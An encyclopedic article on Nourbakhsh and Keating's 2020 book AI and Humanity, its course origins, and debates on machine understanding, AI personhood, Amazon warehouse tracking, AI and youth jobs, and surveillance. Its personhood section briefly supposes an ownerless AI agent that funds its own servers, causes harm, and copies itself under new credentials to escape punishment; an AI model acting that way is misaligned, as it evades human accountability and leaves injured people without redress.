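# AI and Humanity by Illah Nourbakhsh and Jennifer Keating (MIT Press, 2020)

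## The book, its authors and the course behind it

*AI and Humanity* is a 160-page textbook about how artificial intelligence (AI) changes people's work, their freedom to act and their power over one another. Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist, and Jennifer Keating, a literary scholar, wrote it for a first-year course they taught together at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and MIT Press published it in March 2020. In the book's publicity and in related articles, they argue that technical knowledge alone will not explain these changes, and that people also need to examine the words they use for machines, where those words come from, and how people with unequal power have treated each other.

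According to the publisher's description in Penguin Random House's *AI and Humanity* (2020), the book offers "an analytical framing and a common language" for the effects of AI on society. The common language comes from keywords, which are common words with a contested history, such as "labor". Their changing meanings show what people assume when they use them. Four months after publication, Nourbakhsh and Keating spoke at the Chautauqua Institution, a summer lecture community in New York State. Nourbakhsh picked out three words there: agency, equity and power, according to The Chautauquan Daily's *Carnegie Mellon University Panel Talks Importance of Ethical AI* (2020). Agency here means the ability to act and bring about change.

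According to a library catalog's summary of *AI & humanity*, the mixture of disciplines is "necessarily the right way to equip all students and citizens today". The support for this claim is that the material had worked two years in a row in Carnegie Mellon classrooms. That is good evidence that two teachers from distant fields can run such a course, but weak evidence for "necessarily", since nobody compared these students with others who had learned about AI differently.

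### The authors

Nourbakhsh has taught at Carnegie Mellon since 1997. His earlier books include *Robot Futures*, for general readers, and a textbook on mobile robots that he co-wrote, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Illah Nourbakhsh* page. During a leave in 2004, he led the robotics group at NASA's Ames Research Center while the agency was landing its rovers on Mars. He directs the university's CREATE Lab, where researchers make technology for schools and neighborhoods. One project gives preschool children a new way to communicate with their parents.

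The lab takes no defense money. Nourbakhsh said in CBS News' *CMU Robotics Professor Warns Of Growing Technology* that he wanted to build things "that we want people to use", and did not want to spend his time on an advanced killing machine that he hoped nobody would ever need. He added that he respected colleagues who do defense work. His position is relevant to the book's chapter on weapons, because he had already decided not to build them when he and Keating wrote it.

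In April 2018 Carnegie Mellon University made Nourbakhsh its first K&L Gates Professor of Ethics and Computational Technologies (Carnegie Mellon University, 2018). The law firm K&L Gates funded the chair, having given the university $10 million in 2016 for work on the ethics of computing. Nourbakhsh held the chair when the book came out. Carnegie Mellon University reported that it has since passed to Alex John London, and Nourbakhsh now holds a chair in robotics.

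Keating came to AI from Irish literature. According to her curriculum vitae, her 2008 doctoral thesis examined how Irish writers since the early 1980s have represented the Irish language, standard English and Irish-English, and how those choices relate to politics and identity. Her first book, *Language, Identity and Liberation in Contemporary Irish Literature* (2010), won a prize from the American Conference for Irish Studies. In Ireland, the choice of a language, or even of a place name, can mark a speaker's side in a conflict. Studying the politics of such choices is close to asking what people are doing when they say that a machine "reads".

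From 2015 to 2020 Keating was also an assistant dean in Carnegie Mellon's Dietrich College of Humanities and Social Sciences. Her duties included overseeing the first-year seminar program, in which she taught the AI course. In June 2020, three months after the book appeared, she moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where she teaches writing and helps other departments teach it.

### From Belfast to the seminar

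The two had taught together before, in a spring 2015 course with the artist John Carson that had little to do with AI and covered art, conflict and technology in Northern Ireland. Carnegie Mellon University's *New Art, Conflict and Technology Course Travels to Northern Ireland* (2015) describes the course's first trip, when 16 students went to Belfast and met legislators, community activists and a former hunger striker from the Irish Republican Army who had become a writer. Some of the students used audio equipment from Nourbakhsh's lab to record taxi drivers' memories of the Troubles, the decades of violence that began in the 1960s. Keating wanted the students to notice as they worked that rival stories had helped both to start the violence and to end it, and that a recording device affects how people choose to tell a story.

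That course also gave the later one its method. Carson, Keating and Nourbakhsh's poster about it, *Art, Conflict & Technology In the North of Ireland*, lists establishing a shared vocabulary as the first lesson learned. The teachers had taken theirs from *Keywords*, the Welsh critic Raymond Williams's study of how the meanings of contested words have shifted. Artists, engineers and English majors use the same words to mean different things, so a class that mixes them has to agree on meanings early.

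The seminar, "AI and Humanity", began in the fall of 2017. It had 32 first-year students, 16 from the School of Computer Science and the Robotics Institute and 16 from the Dietrich College, according to Keating and Nourbakhsh's *Teaching Artificial Intelligence and Humanity* (2018), a short article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. A roboticist and a humanist were to teach every class together to the mixed group. The seminar was part of the college's new "Grand Challenge" series, in which teams of faculty take on a lasting problem that a single discipline is badly placed to solve. Other seminars dealt with racism and climate change. By the end of October, the college was promoting the AI course among its new offerings in Johndrow's *The Newest Buzzworthy Classes in the Dietrich College* (2017).

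Keating and Nourbakhsh wanted the course in the first term because they hoped that thinking about society would shape a student's whole course of study. Carnegie Mellon had no trouble filling classes on how to build AI, they wrote, but undergraduates were not thinking much about what technologists were doing to the world. An ethics class at the end of a degree would come too late to shape their studies, because by then students have already learned what counts as good engineering. Humanities students had their own reason to take the course, since their classmates would help build the society they were preparing to study.

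The plan demands a lot of one semester. First-year students know little about either field, so the seminar had to teach some robotics and some close reading (the detailed interpretation of a text through its exact words), and then ask students to combine them. The 2018 article offers no evidence on how well this went. Much of it is in the future tense ("students will consider"), and the authors call the course a first experiment, which they hope to refine and see other universities take up. Their picture of what undergraduates have on their minds may well be right, but it is a teacher's impression, and they give no survey to support it.

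They went on refining the seminar, which Keating taught from 2017 to 2019. The Chautauquan Daily's *Carnegie Mellon University Scholars to Join Panel on Ethics and Tech* (2020) traces both the book and its companion website to this "multi-year experiment". Michael Falk, who reviewed the book for a scholarly journal, described it on the Goodreads page for Nourbakhsh and Keating's *AI and Humanity* (2020) as a reworking of the lectures with supplementary material in appendices.

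### The six chapters

The Texas A&M University library's record of Nourbakhsh and Keating's *AI & humanity* (2019) lists the chapter titles. The seminar is the easiest place to see what they refer to. Keating's *R. U. Robot Ready?* (2019), an article in Liberal Education, sets out the seminar's themes in nearly the same order as the chapters, though the course and the textbook may not match at every point.

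The book opens with "Technology & society". The seminar began with the ideas of the "artificial" and "nature", then covered the early internet and early AI systems. Students also studied how people had responded to the printing press, the cotton gin and the steam engine, and whether those responses held any lessons for AI.

Chapter two is "Labor and concepts of the self". A technical course on automation would probably not pair these topics. The seminar covered the individual, narrative and identity first, then labor and the economy. The 2018 article connects the two topics through dignity: automation may leave many people without enough work, yet most people would say that they are more than what they produce for a market. Nourbakhsh's slides for a talk, *AI, Humanity & Education*, begin with the cotton gin and slavery and also go from labor to dignity. The publisher lists Simon Head's *Mindless*,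 a critique of how Amazon monitors and automates its employees' work, among the works the authors examine. Given its subject, it could belong in this chapter or the one on surveillance.

The brackets in the third title, "(In)equality & (Post)humanity", let a reader take each word with or without its prefix. Posthumanity is the condition in which the familiar picture of humans as clearly separate from machines and other animals no longer holds. Some writers use the word for a future in which technology has altered people so much that "human" hardly fits them. Others mean that the picture was always wrong, and that the people who drew it left out much of humanity. The idea has also met resistance. The social theory volume *Post-Human Futures*, for example, defends the view that putting technology into some people's bodies does not cancel their fundamental human qualities.

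Neither of these names is on Keating's list of themes, but the 2018 article gives a reason for putting them together. Slaveholders and colonial rulers used human beings as tools and refused to see individuality or intelligence in them. Anyone who asks whether a machine could count as a person is therefore using a category that people have often denied to other people. The seminar approached this through literature, including the memoir of Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, about manufactured workers.

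The title of the fourth chapter, "Surveillance, information, network", repeats three of the seminar's themes almost word for word. The students looked at how connecting stores of data makes both crude and sophisticated surveillance possible. They also discussed the political conditions under which a population tolerates surveillance or protests against it.

The seminar next covered self-driving vehicles and then autonomous weapons. A machine is autonomous when it operates without step-by-step human control. The fifth chapter's title, "Weaponry, agency, dehumanization", shifts attention from the machine to the people who give up a decision and those who suffer its results.

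The last chapter is "Shaping our future". The seminar also ended with the future, as groups of students wrote their own stories about how people and machines might live together. According to the catalog summary, Nourbakhsh and Keating hope readers will each see a part for themselves in steering that future "in the best possible direction".

The book's examples move, in the publisher's words, from the "apparently benign" Roomba to the "considerably more sinister" Harpy. The Roomba is a vacuum cleaner that finds its own way around a room, and the Harpy is a semi-autonomous weapon that flies over an area in search of enemy radar. Both sense their surroundings and act on them without anyone steering, but a mistake by the Harpy can do more harm. The word "apparently" fits a question Keating raised in 2019, which was how the urgency that people feel about autonomous weapons could carry over to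 "seemingly more innocuous technologies". A household robot is a gentle place to start asking who is in control. The Harpy is the older of the two machines. Israel was already exporting it in the 1990s, and the first Roomba went on sale in 2002, so the weapon did not develop from the appliance.

### Publication, and what came after

The publisher lists the hardcover of Nourbakhsh and Keating's *AI and Humanity* (2020) at $35, with a publication date of March 10, 2020. A trade database dates the ebook to February. On February 24, Carnegie Mellon University (2020) announced that the book would be out the following month. It planned a celebration for that same week with a lecture by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "Technology Is Driving the Future, but Who Is Steering?"

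Texas A&M's library catalog and one other library's catalog date Nourbakhsh and Keating's *AI and Humanity* to 2019 rather than 2020. Both put the year in square brackets, which usually means that a cataloger supplied it. The book's Library of Congress number, given as 2019029886 in a bookseller's listing, probably explains the date. The first four digits are a year, and the Library of Congress often assigns the number before a book is printed, so catalogers who worked from that early record would have seen 2019. Anyone citing the book will therefore find both years, and both "AI and" and "AI &" in the title, for a single edition.

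The book had been out for more than two and a half years when ChatGPT arrived in late 2022 and, according to ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, gained a million users within days. Nourbakhsh and Keating were writing about an earlier kind of AI. Besides the Roomba and the Harpy, their articles of 2018 and 2019 discuss self-driving cars, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and IBM's Watson, which had won a television quiz show and which IBM was then promoting to hospitals. Programs that write fluent prose on request, which many people now think of first when they think of AI, were not yet in general use.

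Both authors have since spoken publicly about newer AI systems. Keating led a discussion in Cape Town in May 2023 on ChatGPT and "Mimicry, Authorship & Authentic Utterance", and in January 2024 she and Nourbakhsh spoke to an association of independent colleges about AI and the responsibility of higher education. The spring 2026 seminar in Carnegie Mellon's first-year series was titled "AI, Humanity, and the Future of Knowledge and Creativity", according to the university's *Grand Challenge First-Year Seminar* page.

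## The argument about language and personhood

Students in the seminar built their shared vocabulary from two reference books, which Keating named in *Liberal Education*. One was Raymond Williams's *Keywords*, already in use on the Belfast course. The other was *Keywords for Today*, a 2018 successor by scholars who wanted to update his work.

### How to study a keyword

In *Keywords*, Williams (1983) recalled returning to Cambridge from the army in 1945 and hearing "culture" far more often, in senses that were unclear to him. He had known it as a word people used in teashops to suggest social superiority, and as his friends' word for writing poems or making films. Now literary critics used it for a set of values, and other people used it for a whole way of life, as in "American culture". Some years later he looked it up in the Oxford English Dictionary and found that the changes in meaning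 that puzzled him had begun in the early nineteenth century. They seemed connected to changes in the meanings of "class", "industry" and "democracy".

Williams thought a definition was enough for "barley" or "barn", but not for words that involve ideas and values. For those words the range of meanings matters, and people in an argument tend to pick whichever dictionary meaning suits them. So he collected examples of a word in use, traced how its senses had changed, and asked what relationships between people lay behind them. A word's origin might give him a clue, but he refused to use it to decide what the word should mean now.

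The Keywords Project, which wrote *Keywords for Today*, works through each word in a fixed order, according to its *Research and Discussion*: the word's contested present meanings, its early history, the new senses it gained in social debates, its technical uses, and related words. The book has about 85 new entries and about 40 updated ones from Williams, according to the project's *About Keywords for Today*. It leaves out "labor" and "work", so anyone teaching about AI and labor has to go back to Williams's older entries. Colin MacCabe, who founded the project, regretted the omission in an interview for The Outline's *How do you tell what words mean?*, partly because of the debates about AI. His colleague Holly Yanacek suggested adding "intelligence".

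Williams wrote that understanding the complexities of "class" does very little to resolve actual class struggles, but that studying words can offer "that extra edge of consciousness". Moran (2021) points out that he first meant *Keywords* as an appendix to a history of social change, so he never intended the words to stand alone. The seminar followed this approach by teaching vocabulary alongside the history of technology.

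### "Agency" in a child and in a robot

In July 2019 four students took a follow-up research course with Keating and Nourbakhsh on how technology affects education. They began with a review article about social robots that act as tutors. One student, who was about to start a second year in computer science, asked how a robot in the room might alter a child's developing sense of agency, compared with a tutoring program on a screen. The student cited a definition of agency, "an ability to act and exact change", and asked what agency could mean as a feature of a machine. Keating described the long discussion that followed but did not report an answer.

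The Keywords Project's steps are a good way to take the question further. In ordinary English, an agent may act for himself or for somebody else, as an estate agent does, and the word has had both senses for centuries. A cleaning agent is a substance with an effect. Teachers and sociologists use "agency" for people's power to shape their own lives, often when somebody is limiting that power. In AI research, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The student's definition is loose enough to cover nearly all of these, possibly including cleaning agents.

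Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give agency a more exact technical sense. They split it into seven capacities that a system can have to varying degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. On this account, a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust has a little agency. A tutoring robot that tracks a pupil's mistakes and picks the next exercise would too.

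But the child's agency differs from the robot's in kind as well as amount. A teacher wants the child to learn that her own choices make a difference, and a robot that chooses very well might leave her fewer to make. Only a study of children could show whether it does. The old sense of agency, acting for somebody else, also raises a question that the seven capacities leave out, which is whether the robot works for the child, the school or the company that sells it.

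### Watson and Frederick Douglass

In *Teaching Artificial Intelligence and Humanity*, Keating and Nourbakhsh also examined the words "read", "understand" and "learn", using IBM's Watson as their example. They quoted a user named Miyano, who said in 2016 that understanding cancer was beyond a human being but that "Watson can read, understand and learn". Most press coverage, they wrote, personified Watson, but specialists at a Rice University conference on the future of work called such systems tools. Keating and Nourbakhsh thought that specialists are more careful because they know how the machine works, and that engineers and doctors often fail to correct journalists.

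IBM had a larger part in this than their account suggests, because the journalists were often repeating its sales pitch. IT Jungle's *Watson's Prodigy Leads Power Systems Into The Cognitive Era* reports that Manoj Saxena, who led IBM's Watson business, said Watson could "read and understand" a large hospital's entire medical records in six seconds. High's *The Era of Cognitive Systems*, an IBM guide for business leaders, presents Watson as the first step into a new era of computing and promises help to "understand" complex data.

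Nourbakhsh and Keating then turn to Frederick Douglass. While he was enslaved, Sophia Auld began to teach him the alphabet and some short words. Her husband stopped her, saying that teaching a slave to read was "unlawful, as well as unsafe" and that reading would make Douglass forever unfit to be a slave. Nourbakhsh and Keating conclude that literacy gave Douglass a way to act as a free man before the law recognized him as one. It also let him join a society of readers as an equal while the law classed him as property. The words "read" and "learn" therefore have a history of exclusion. They argue that people who use these words freely of a machine hint that it has a standing that their predecessors denied to human beings.

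The last step of the argument is the weakest. Shops have used scanners that "read" barcodes for decades, and nobody thinks more highly of the scanners because of the word. A human name, a marketing campaign and success on a quiz show may together suggest that a machine is a kind of person, but then the verb is only a small part of the cause. And Auld forbade Douglass's lessons because he expected them to work. Slaveholders suppressed a real ability that threatened them, while IBM advertised a doubtful one to help sales. In both cases someone with power decided what to say about another's abilities, which is a stronger parallel than the one about status.

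Some readers will find any comparison between slavery and AI misplaced, or demeaning to the people who were enslaved, because it puts Douglass's struggle for freedom next to a commercial product. It can also leave the impression that enslaved people had to earn their place in humanity by learning to read. Nourbakhsh and Keating limit the comparison, writing that it is "not the same scenario with AI because the machine is not human". Their subject is how the powerful have treated other people, and they don't use the machine to represent the slave. That answers the charge that they equate slaves with machines, but it does not fully answer the complaint about literacy. They write that Douglass's capacity to learn "suggests his equal position" with other members of society, though people who never learned to read were also his equals.

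Other writers on AI apply the language of slavery to living people, which does not require comparing machines to slaves. In *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?*, McKeown (2026) reports that the Catholic theologian Léocadie Lushombo praised Pope Leo XIV for including digital workers in his teaching on AI and urged people to find out how the products they use affect others.

### What Watson did in hospitals

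A few months before the 2018 article appeared, reporters from the medical news site STAT published an investigation of Watson for Oncology, the version IBM sold to advise on cancer treatment. Scientific American reprinted it as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The system searched the medical literature and showed doctors relevant articles, but its recommendations came from a couple of dozen physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, who had specified how they would treat each type of patient. It did not learn from whether patients lived or died. The reporters compared it to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside.

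Some hospitals that used Watson did not realize that they were mostly getting the opinion of one American hospital. A medical director at one of them, in Florida, said he told patients it was like "a worldwide consultation". This is better evidence for Keating and Nourbakhsh's worry than anything in Douglass, because here describing Watson as reading and understanding had practical effects. It hid the doctors whose judgment patients were relying on, so patients could not question them.

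Keating and Nourbakhsh objected to the way people talked about Watson but accepted much of what IBM said it could do. They wrote that Watson's capacity to process data "rivals that of a practicing physician" and that it was rapidly becoming more sophisticated. They also quoted a 2013 magazine article reporting that Memorial Sloan Kettering was feeding Watson information from real cases. According to Fortune (2018), a later STAT report found that Watson's trainers had used hypothetical cases instead of real patient data.

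Reports on Watson's performance were mixed. Doctors in India and Southeast Asia told STAT that it saved them time. In some countries its advice matched that of local oncologists in as many as 96 percent of cases for certain cancers, but in an unpublished Danish study the figure was about 33 percent, and the hospital decided not to buy Watson. Agreement would show only that Watson could apply existing practice, not improve on it. STAT later reported that, according to internal IBM documents, company specialists and customers had found "unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". IBM disputed that account, and Fortune noted that no patients were harmed.

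The MD Anderson cancer center in Houston spent more than three years and $60 million on its own Watson adviser before abandoning it. In early 2022 IBM agreed to sell its Watson Health business. IBM had spent over $5 billion buying companies to help train Watson, according to Current Analysis' *IBM Sells Watson Health* (2022).

### Whether newer systems learn and understand

In 2018 Keating and Nourbakhsh asked whether Watson's processing was "truly reading or understanding". "No" was a reasonable answer for Watson for Oncology. That answer is much harder to defend for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which gain most of their abilities by learning to predict the next piece of a text.

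"Learn" is the easier word to justify. Chai and Railton define learning as detecting that an outcome differs from what was expected and revising the expectation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, and its developers argued that it improved as they removed human guidance. Anyone who accepts this definition can say that AlphaZero learned chess, whatever they think about its inner life.

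*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes the most detailed case for applying the word "understand" to these models. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of how things connect, and they look for it inside the models at three levels.

At the lowest level, a model has concepts. Researchers studying Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet found a pattern of internal activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the pattern affected the model's answers and did not merely accompany talk of the bridge.

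At the second level, a model connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. At the third, it finds a compact principle that covers many facts it had memorized. One researcher saw a sign of this after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation. The model had seemed only to memorize its examples, but it suddenly became good at new ones. When this happens, a model's internal workings usually become simpler.

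Beckmann and Queloz do not claim that models understand as people do. The same model may use a real principle for one task and a crude rule of thumb or a memorized passage for another, and a correct answer does not show which it used. Their conclusion also depends heavily on what they take understanding to be. Someone who believes that understanding requires conscious experience could accept every experiment and still refuse to call what models do "understanding".

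*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) went further and argued that current language models have general intelligence. One of its four authors, the philosopher David Danks, had been a guest speaker in the seminar. According to Johnson's report for the University of California, the paper argues that critics ask more of machines than of people. No individual knows everything, and people have false memories too. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, so, it argues, a lack of bodily skills should not count against a machine either. *Turing cycles* (2026), a critical reply, objected that the paper slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A keyword study would start with that kind of slip, since the second phrase has its own history and expectations.

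This work undercuts the suspicion that words like "understand" are simply false when applied to machines. Williams does too, since he would not accept a word's original meaning as decisive. Arguing that machines cannot read because reading began as something people did would be a poor use of his method. But the same work gives little support to granting machines a new status. A model may have the kind of understanding that Beckmann and Queloz describe without anyone having obligations to it, and human beings have rights whether or not they can read.

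### Who answers for a machine

Keating and Nourbakhsh's second objection to treating machines as persons does not depend on what the machines can do. In 2018 legal experts were considering legal personhood for self-driving cars, so that each car could be liable for its own accidents. A legal person can hold rights and duties in law, and corporations have a limited form of this status. Keating and Nourbakhsh wrote that corporations received it to shield individuals from responsibility and blame, and that personhood for AI would shield companies and engineers in the same way. Even the single name "Watson" misled people, because IBM built a separate system, with its own data, for each field.

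The comparison with corporations is only partly right, because personhood also gives an injured party somebody to sue. In Britain, companies could register as legal persons from 1844, but shareholders gained a general right to limited liability, which protected their own money, only in 1855. Whether a legal person shields the people behind it therefore depends on the rules that come with the status, including how much money it must hold and when a court can go after its owners.

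In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make a serious argument for AI personhood on grounds of accountability. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant separately, so an AI system could be open to punishment without having a vote. They compare this to maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, because the owner may be far away or hidden behind shell companies. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and then causes harm. A court would find no responsible human, but it could seize the agent's funds or shut down its software.

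This is a good answer for machines that have no owner, but a worse one for those that do. For machines with owners, Leibo and colleagues suggest a fund like the *peculium* of Roman law, which a slave owner set aside so that a slave could do business. The owner's liability was capped at the value of the fund. A modern version would pay victims something, but a low cap would also give companies the shield that Keating and Nourbakhsh feared. All four authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in where such a cap is set. They admit that an agent facing punishment might copy itself and start again under new credentials.

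Nourbakhsh and Keating also point out that courts treated escaped slaves as quasi-persons to hold them responsible for their actions. The history of slavery is more useful here than in the argument about reading, because it shows that a legal system can call someone a person for the purpose of punishment while granting them almost nothing else that comes with personhood.

A claim that people owe something to a machine for its own sake needs different support, such as evidence that the machine can suffer. In *The Line*, Boyle (2024) describes how Blake Lemoine told *The Washington Post* in 2022 that he thought the computer system he worked with was sentient. Leibo and colleagues avoid the question of consciousness and give a more indirect reason for treating some machines well. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their bomb-disposal robots names and promotions, and some risked their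 lives for them, even though they knew the robots could not suffer. Kant thought that cruelty to animals makes people crueler to each other, and a similar argument might cover machines that people live and work with. But companies profit from attachment and can design a machine to look vulnerable, so strong feelings about a machine are poor evidence that it deserves protection.

Pope Leo XIV argued for human accountability when he addressed AI scientists on October 30, 2026. "Machines are tools, not persons," he said, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He warned that rights or legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility and leave those who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". Keating and Nourbakhsh made a similar argument in 2018. The objection is strong when a company tries to blame its product for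 harm, but when an AI agent has no owner, there may be no human to hold responsible.

The law has not settled the matter. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system of controls in which every duty would belong to an existing legal person, and nobody could register an agent without a clear owner. An agent that lost its owner would lose its authority once its credentials expired, and participating networks and services would refuse to deal with it. This would handle ownerless agents without making them persons, provided they could not turn to networks or services outside the system. The proposal leaves open whether the law should ever recognize such an agent as a person, and on what conditions.

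## The argument about power: labor, inequality, surveillance and weapons

Nourbakhsh and Keating's second main claim is that AI matters mainly because it gives some people power over others. In *Teaching Artificial Intelligence and Humanity*, they drew on the history of slavery and colonial rule and added that people arguably still treat one another as tools. A year later, in *Liberal Education*, Keating wrote more directly that the seminar considered how relationships with machines "shape and reconfigure human-to-human relationships and negotiations of power".

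If they are right, the same technology should affect people differently depending on who controls it and who can object. Amazon's warehouses are a good place to test this, because the company runs similar ones in countries with very different labor relations.

### Amazon's warehouses

Simon Head's *Mindless* (2014), one of the works the book examines, is about what he calls Computer Business Systems, programs that managers use to measure everything that happens in a factory, warehouse or depot (Kirkus Reviews, *Mindless*). In *The Programmed Prospect Before Us*, Skidelsky (2014) traces Head's thesis back to Adam Smith, who saw that dividing the work in a pin factory raised output but left workers ignorant, since none of them needed to know how to make a whole pin.

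Head's account of Amazon in ZNetwork's *Excerpted from “Mindless”* starts with the methods of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer of the 1890s. A manager following Taylor splits a job into steps lasting seconds, finds the fastest way to do each, and makes everyone work that way. Amazon added constant tracking. In Rugeley, England, workers carried devices that showed them which route to walk, set a time for the trip and recorded whether they met it. Managers saw the results immediately. In Allentown, Pennsylvania, Amazon warned one woman, who worked shifts of up to eleven hours, about several unproductive minutes and eventually fired her.

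Amazon also raised its targets. After Mark Zweifel had worked at Allentown for six months, his target doubled from 250 units an hour to 500. He was 22 and could keep up, but he saw older workers fall behind, and Amazon fired most of them. A temporary worker in his fifties had to pick 1,200 items in ten hours, or one every thirty seconds. By the time he lost his job, only three of the hundred temporary workers hired with him were left.

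Head does not think the technology made this inevitable. In a second excerpt, published in Salon as *Amazon's near sweatshops and awful conditions* (2014), he compares two factories that used the same kind of computer-controlled machine tools. At Chemnitz in eastern Germany in 1992, he watched machinists work out, without a manager supervising, how to make trial engine parts for Mercedes-Benz. At Caterpillar in Peoria, Illinois, in 2001, managers gave such work to a small team in a separate building and kept most of the workforce unskilled. Head attributes the difference to unions, training and business culture.

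Two factory visits nine years apart cannot prove that, and Head admits that most Amazon warehouse work is unskilled by nature. His evidence from Germany is also mixed. Amazon faced works councils, a large union and critical politicians there, and its German chief said after a scandal that he would welcome more works councils. But a strong national labor movement was evidently not enough to prevent the conditions in one of Head's harshest descriptions, which comes from Augsburg, where a student said foremen reprimanded packers for talking and recorded their trips to the bathroom.

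Head concedes that in purely monetary terms, customers would lose far more from gentler warehouses than employees would gain, but he answers that money is the wrong measure. Nourbakhsh and Keating's idea of dignity supplies a reason. If people are more than what they produce for a market, faster delivery does not make up for treating workers as equipment.

Nourbakhsh and Keating wanted students to test the idea that people's worth does not depend on what they produce. This idea does not fit easily with the book's warning that under-employment threatens dignity, because if it is true, losing work cannot reduce a person's worth. The concern about unemployment then becomes one about power, because losing work can leave people with less money and fewer ways to refuse bad treatment.

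Amazon employees told members of the European Parliament that opaque algorithms keep raising their targets, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (2026). Li Andersson, the left-wing Finnish member who presented their report, said that for working faster "you are rewarded with having to work even faster". Amazon managers denied monitoring individuals, which is hard to reconcile with Fairwork's (2024) account of British workers working to an algorithmic pace target they call the "rate". Amazon holds the records of individual warnings that would help settle the matter.

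The best evidence of how such targets affect people may come from Amazon itself. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* describes Project Soteria, an internal study that found two policies lowered the risk of injury. The Senate committee's report cited company documents in which leaders declined to make the policies permanent because they might "negatively impact" productivity. Amazon replied that a second team had checked the findings and judged them invalid.

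### Fewer first jobs

Besides tracking people at work, AI might keep others from getting jobs, though the evidence for this is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among those aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew about 10 percent in less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones.

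Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no widespread loss of jobs. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines came mostly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Base pay hardly adjusted, so there is little sign yet that employers are using AI to push down the wages of the workers they keep. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of it began before ChatGPT.

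Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Between 2022 and 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI. In jobs where AI could more easily replace people, it fell only from 3.2 to 3 percent. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the jobs where it could more easily replace people.

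The two studies may both be right. Statistics Canada's age group includes teenagers working in shops and restaurants, and counting them could hide a decline among recent graduates. Researchers at the Bank of Canada also found that people in highly exposed occupations were having more trouble finding work, though they were no more likely to lose it. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. AI may be making some careers harder to start, but nobody has yet separated its effect from those of tariffs, immigration and the hiring boom after the pandemic.

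### Which gaps widen

Keating wrote in Liberal Education that AI can "diminish or exacerbate socioeconomic disparity", without predicting which would happen. Her examples include algorithms that narrow a pool of job applicants and people who lack fair access to the internet. An employer that trains such an algorithm on past hiring decisions can repeat old prejudices on a much larger scale. A person without a good connection may never see the services meant to help them.

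Ownership can also create inequality. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Feeding the Machine* summarizes a book that attributes "infrastructural power" to the companies that control the computing power and storage needed to train large models. The workers who label data and moderate content for those models have little say over how the companies use the results.

AI can also narrow the gaps between workers by making expertise more widely available. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson and two other economists studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped novices far more than experts. The assistant had learned patterns from the best agents' conversations, so novices could do some of what experts do. But the employer could also use the experts' skill without them, which gave it more bargaining power over all the agents.

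Together with the payroll data, this suggests that AI may help the novices who get hired while employers hire fewer of them. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the approach of Manning and Aguirre (2026), who asked which exposed workers could most easily adapt if they lost their jobs. Most were reasonably well placed to adapt, but about six million Americans were not, and most of those were women in clerical work. Exposure alone is therefore a poor guide to who will suffer, because savings, age and the local job market also matter.

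### Alexa in Belfast, car data in Johannesburg

In *Liberal Education*, Keating proposed two thought experiments about surveillance. In one, the British military uses Amazon's Alexa in people's homes during the Troubles. In the other, South Africa's apartheid government uses travel data collected by self-driving cars to monitor Black, Indian and other populations. She gives each only part of a sentence, but both are worth working through.

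In Northern Ireland the army relied on patrols, house searches and informers, and its knowledge was often poor. When it began detaining people without trial in August 1971, it worked from outdated lists and seized many who had no part in the violence. To learn what was said inside a home, someone had to plant a microphone or persuade a person there to talk, whereas a household with a smart speaker has already bought and installed a microphone. Recordings would also let officials search the past conversations of anyone they came to suspect, and whether a family said "Derry" or "Londonderry" could help them sort families by political loyalty.

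The army would still need Amazon's help, or a way to do without it, because the speakers normally send audio to the company only after someone says a wake word. People planning violence would quickly learn to talk elsewhere, so the army would mostly be listening to everyone else. Better recordings might have spared some innocent people from detention in 1971, but only if the authorities had wanted to be accurate.

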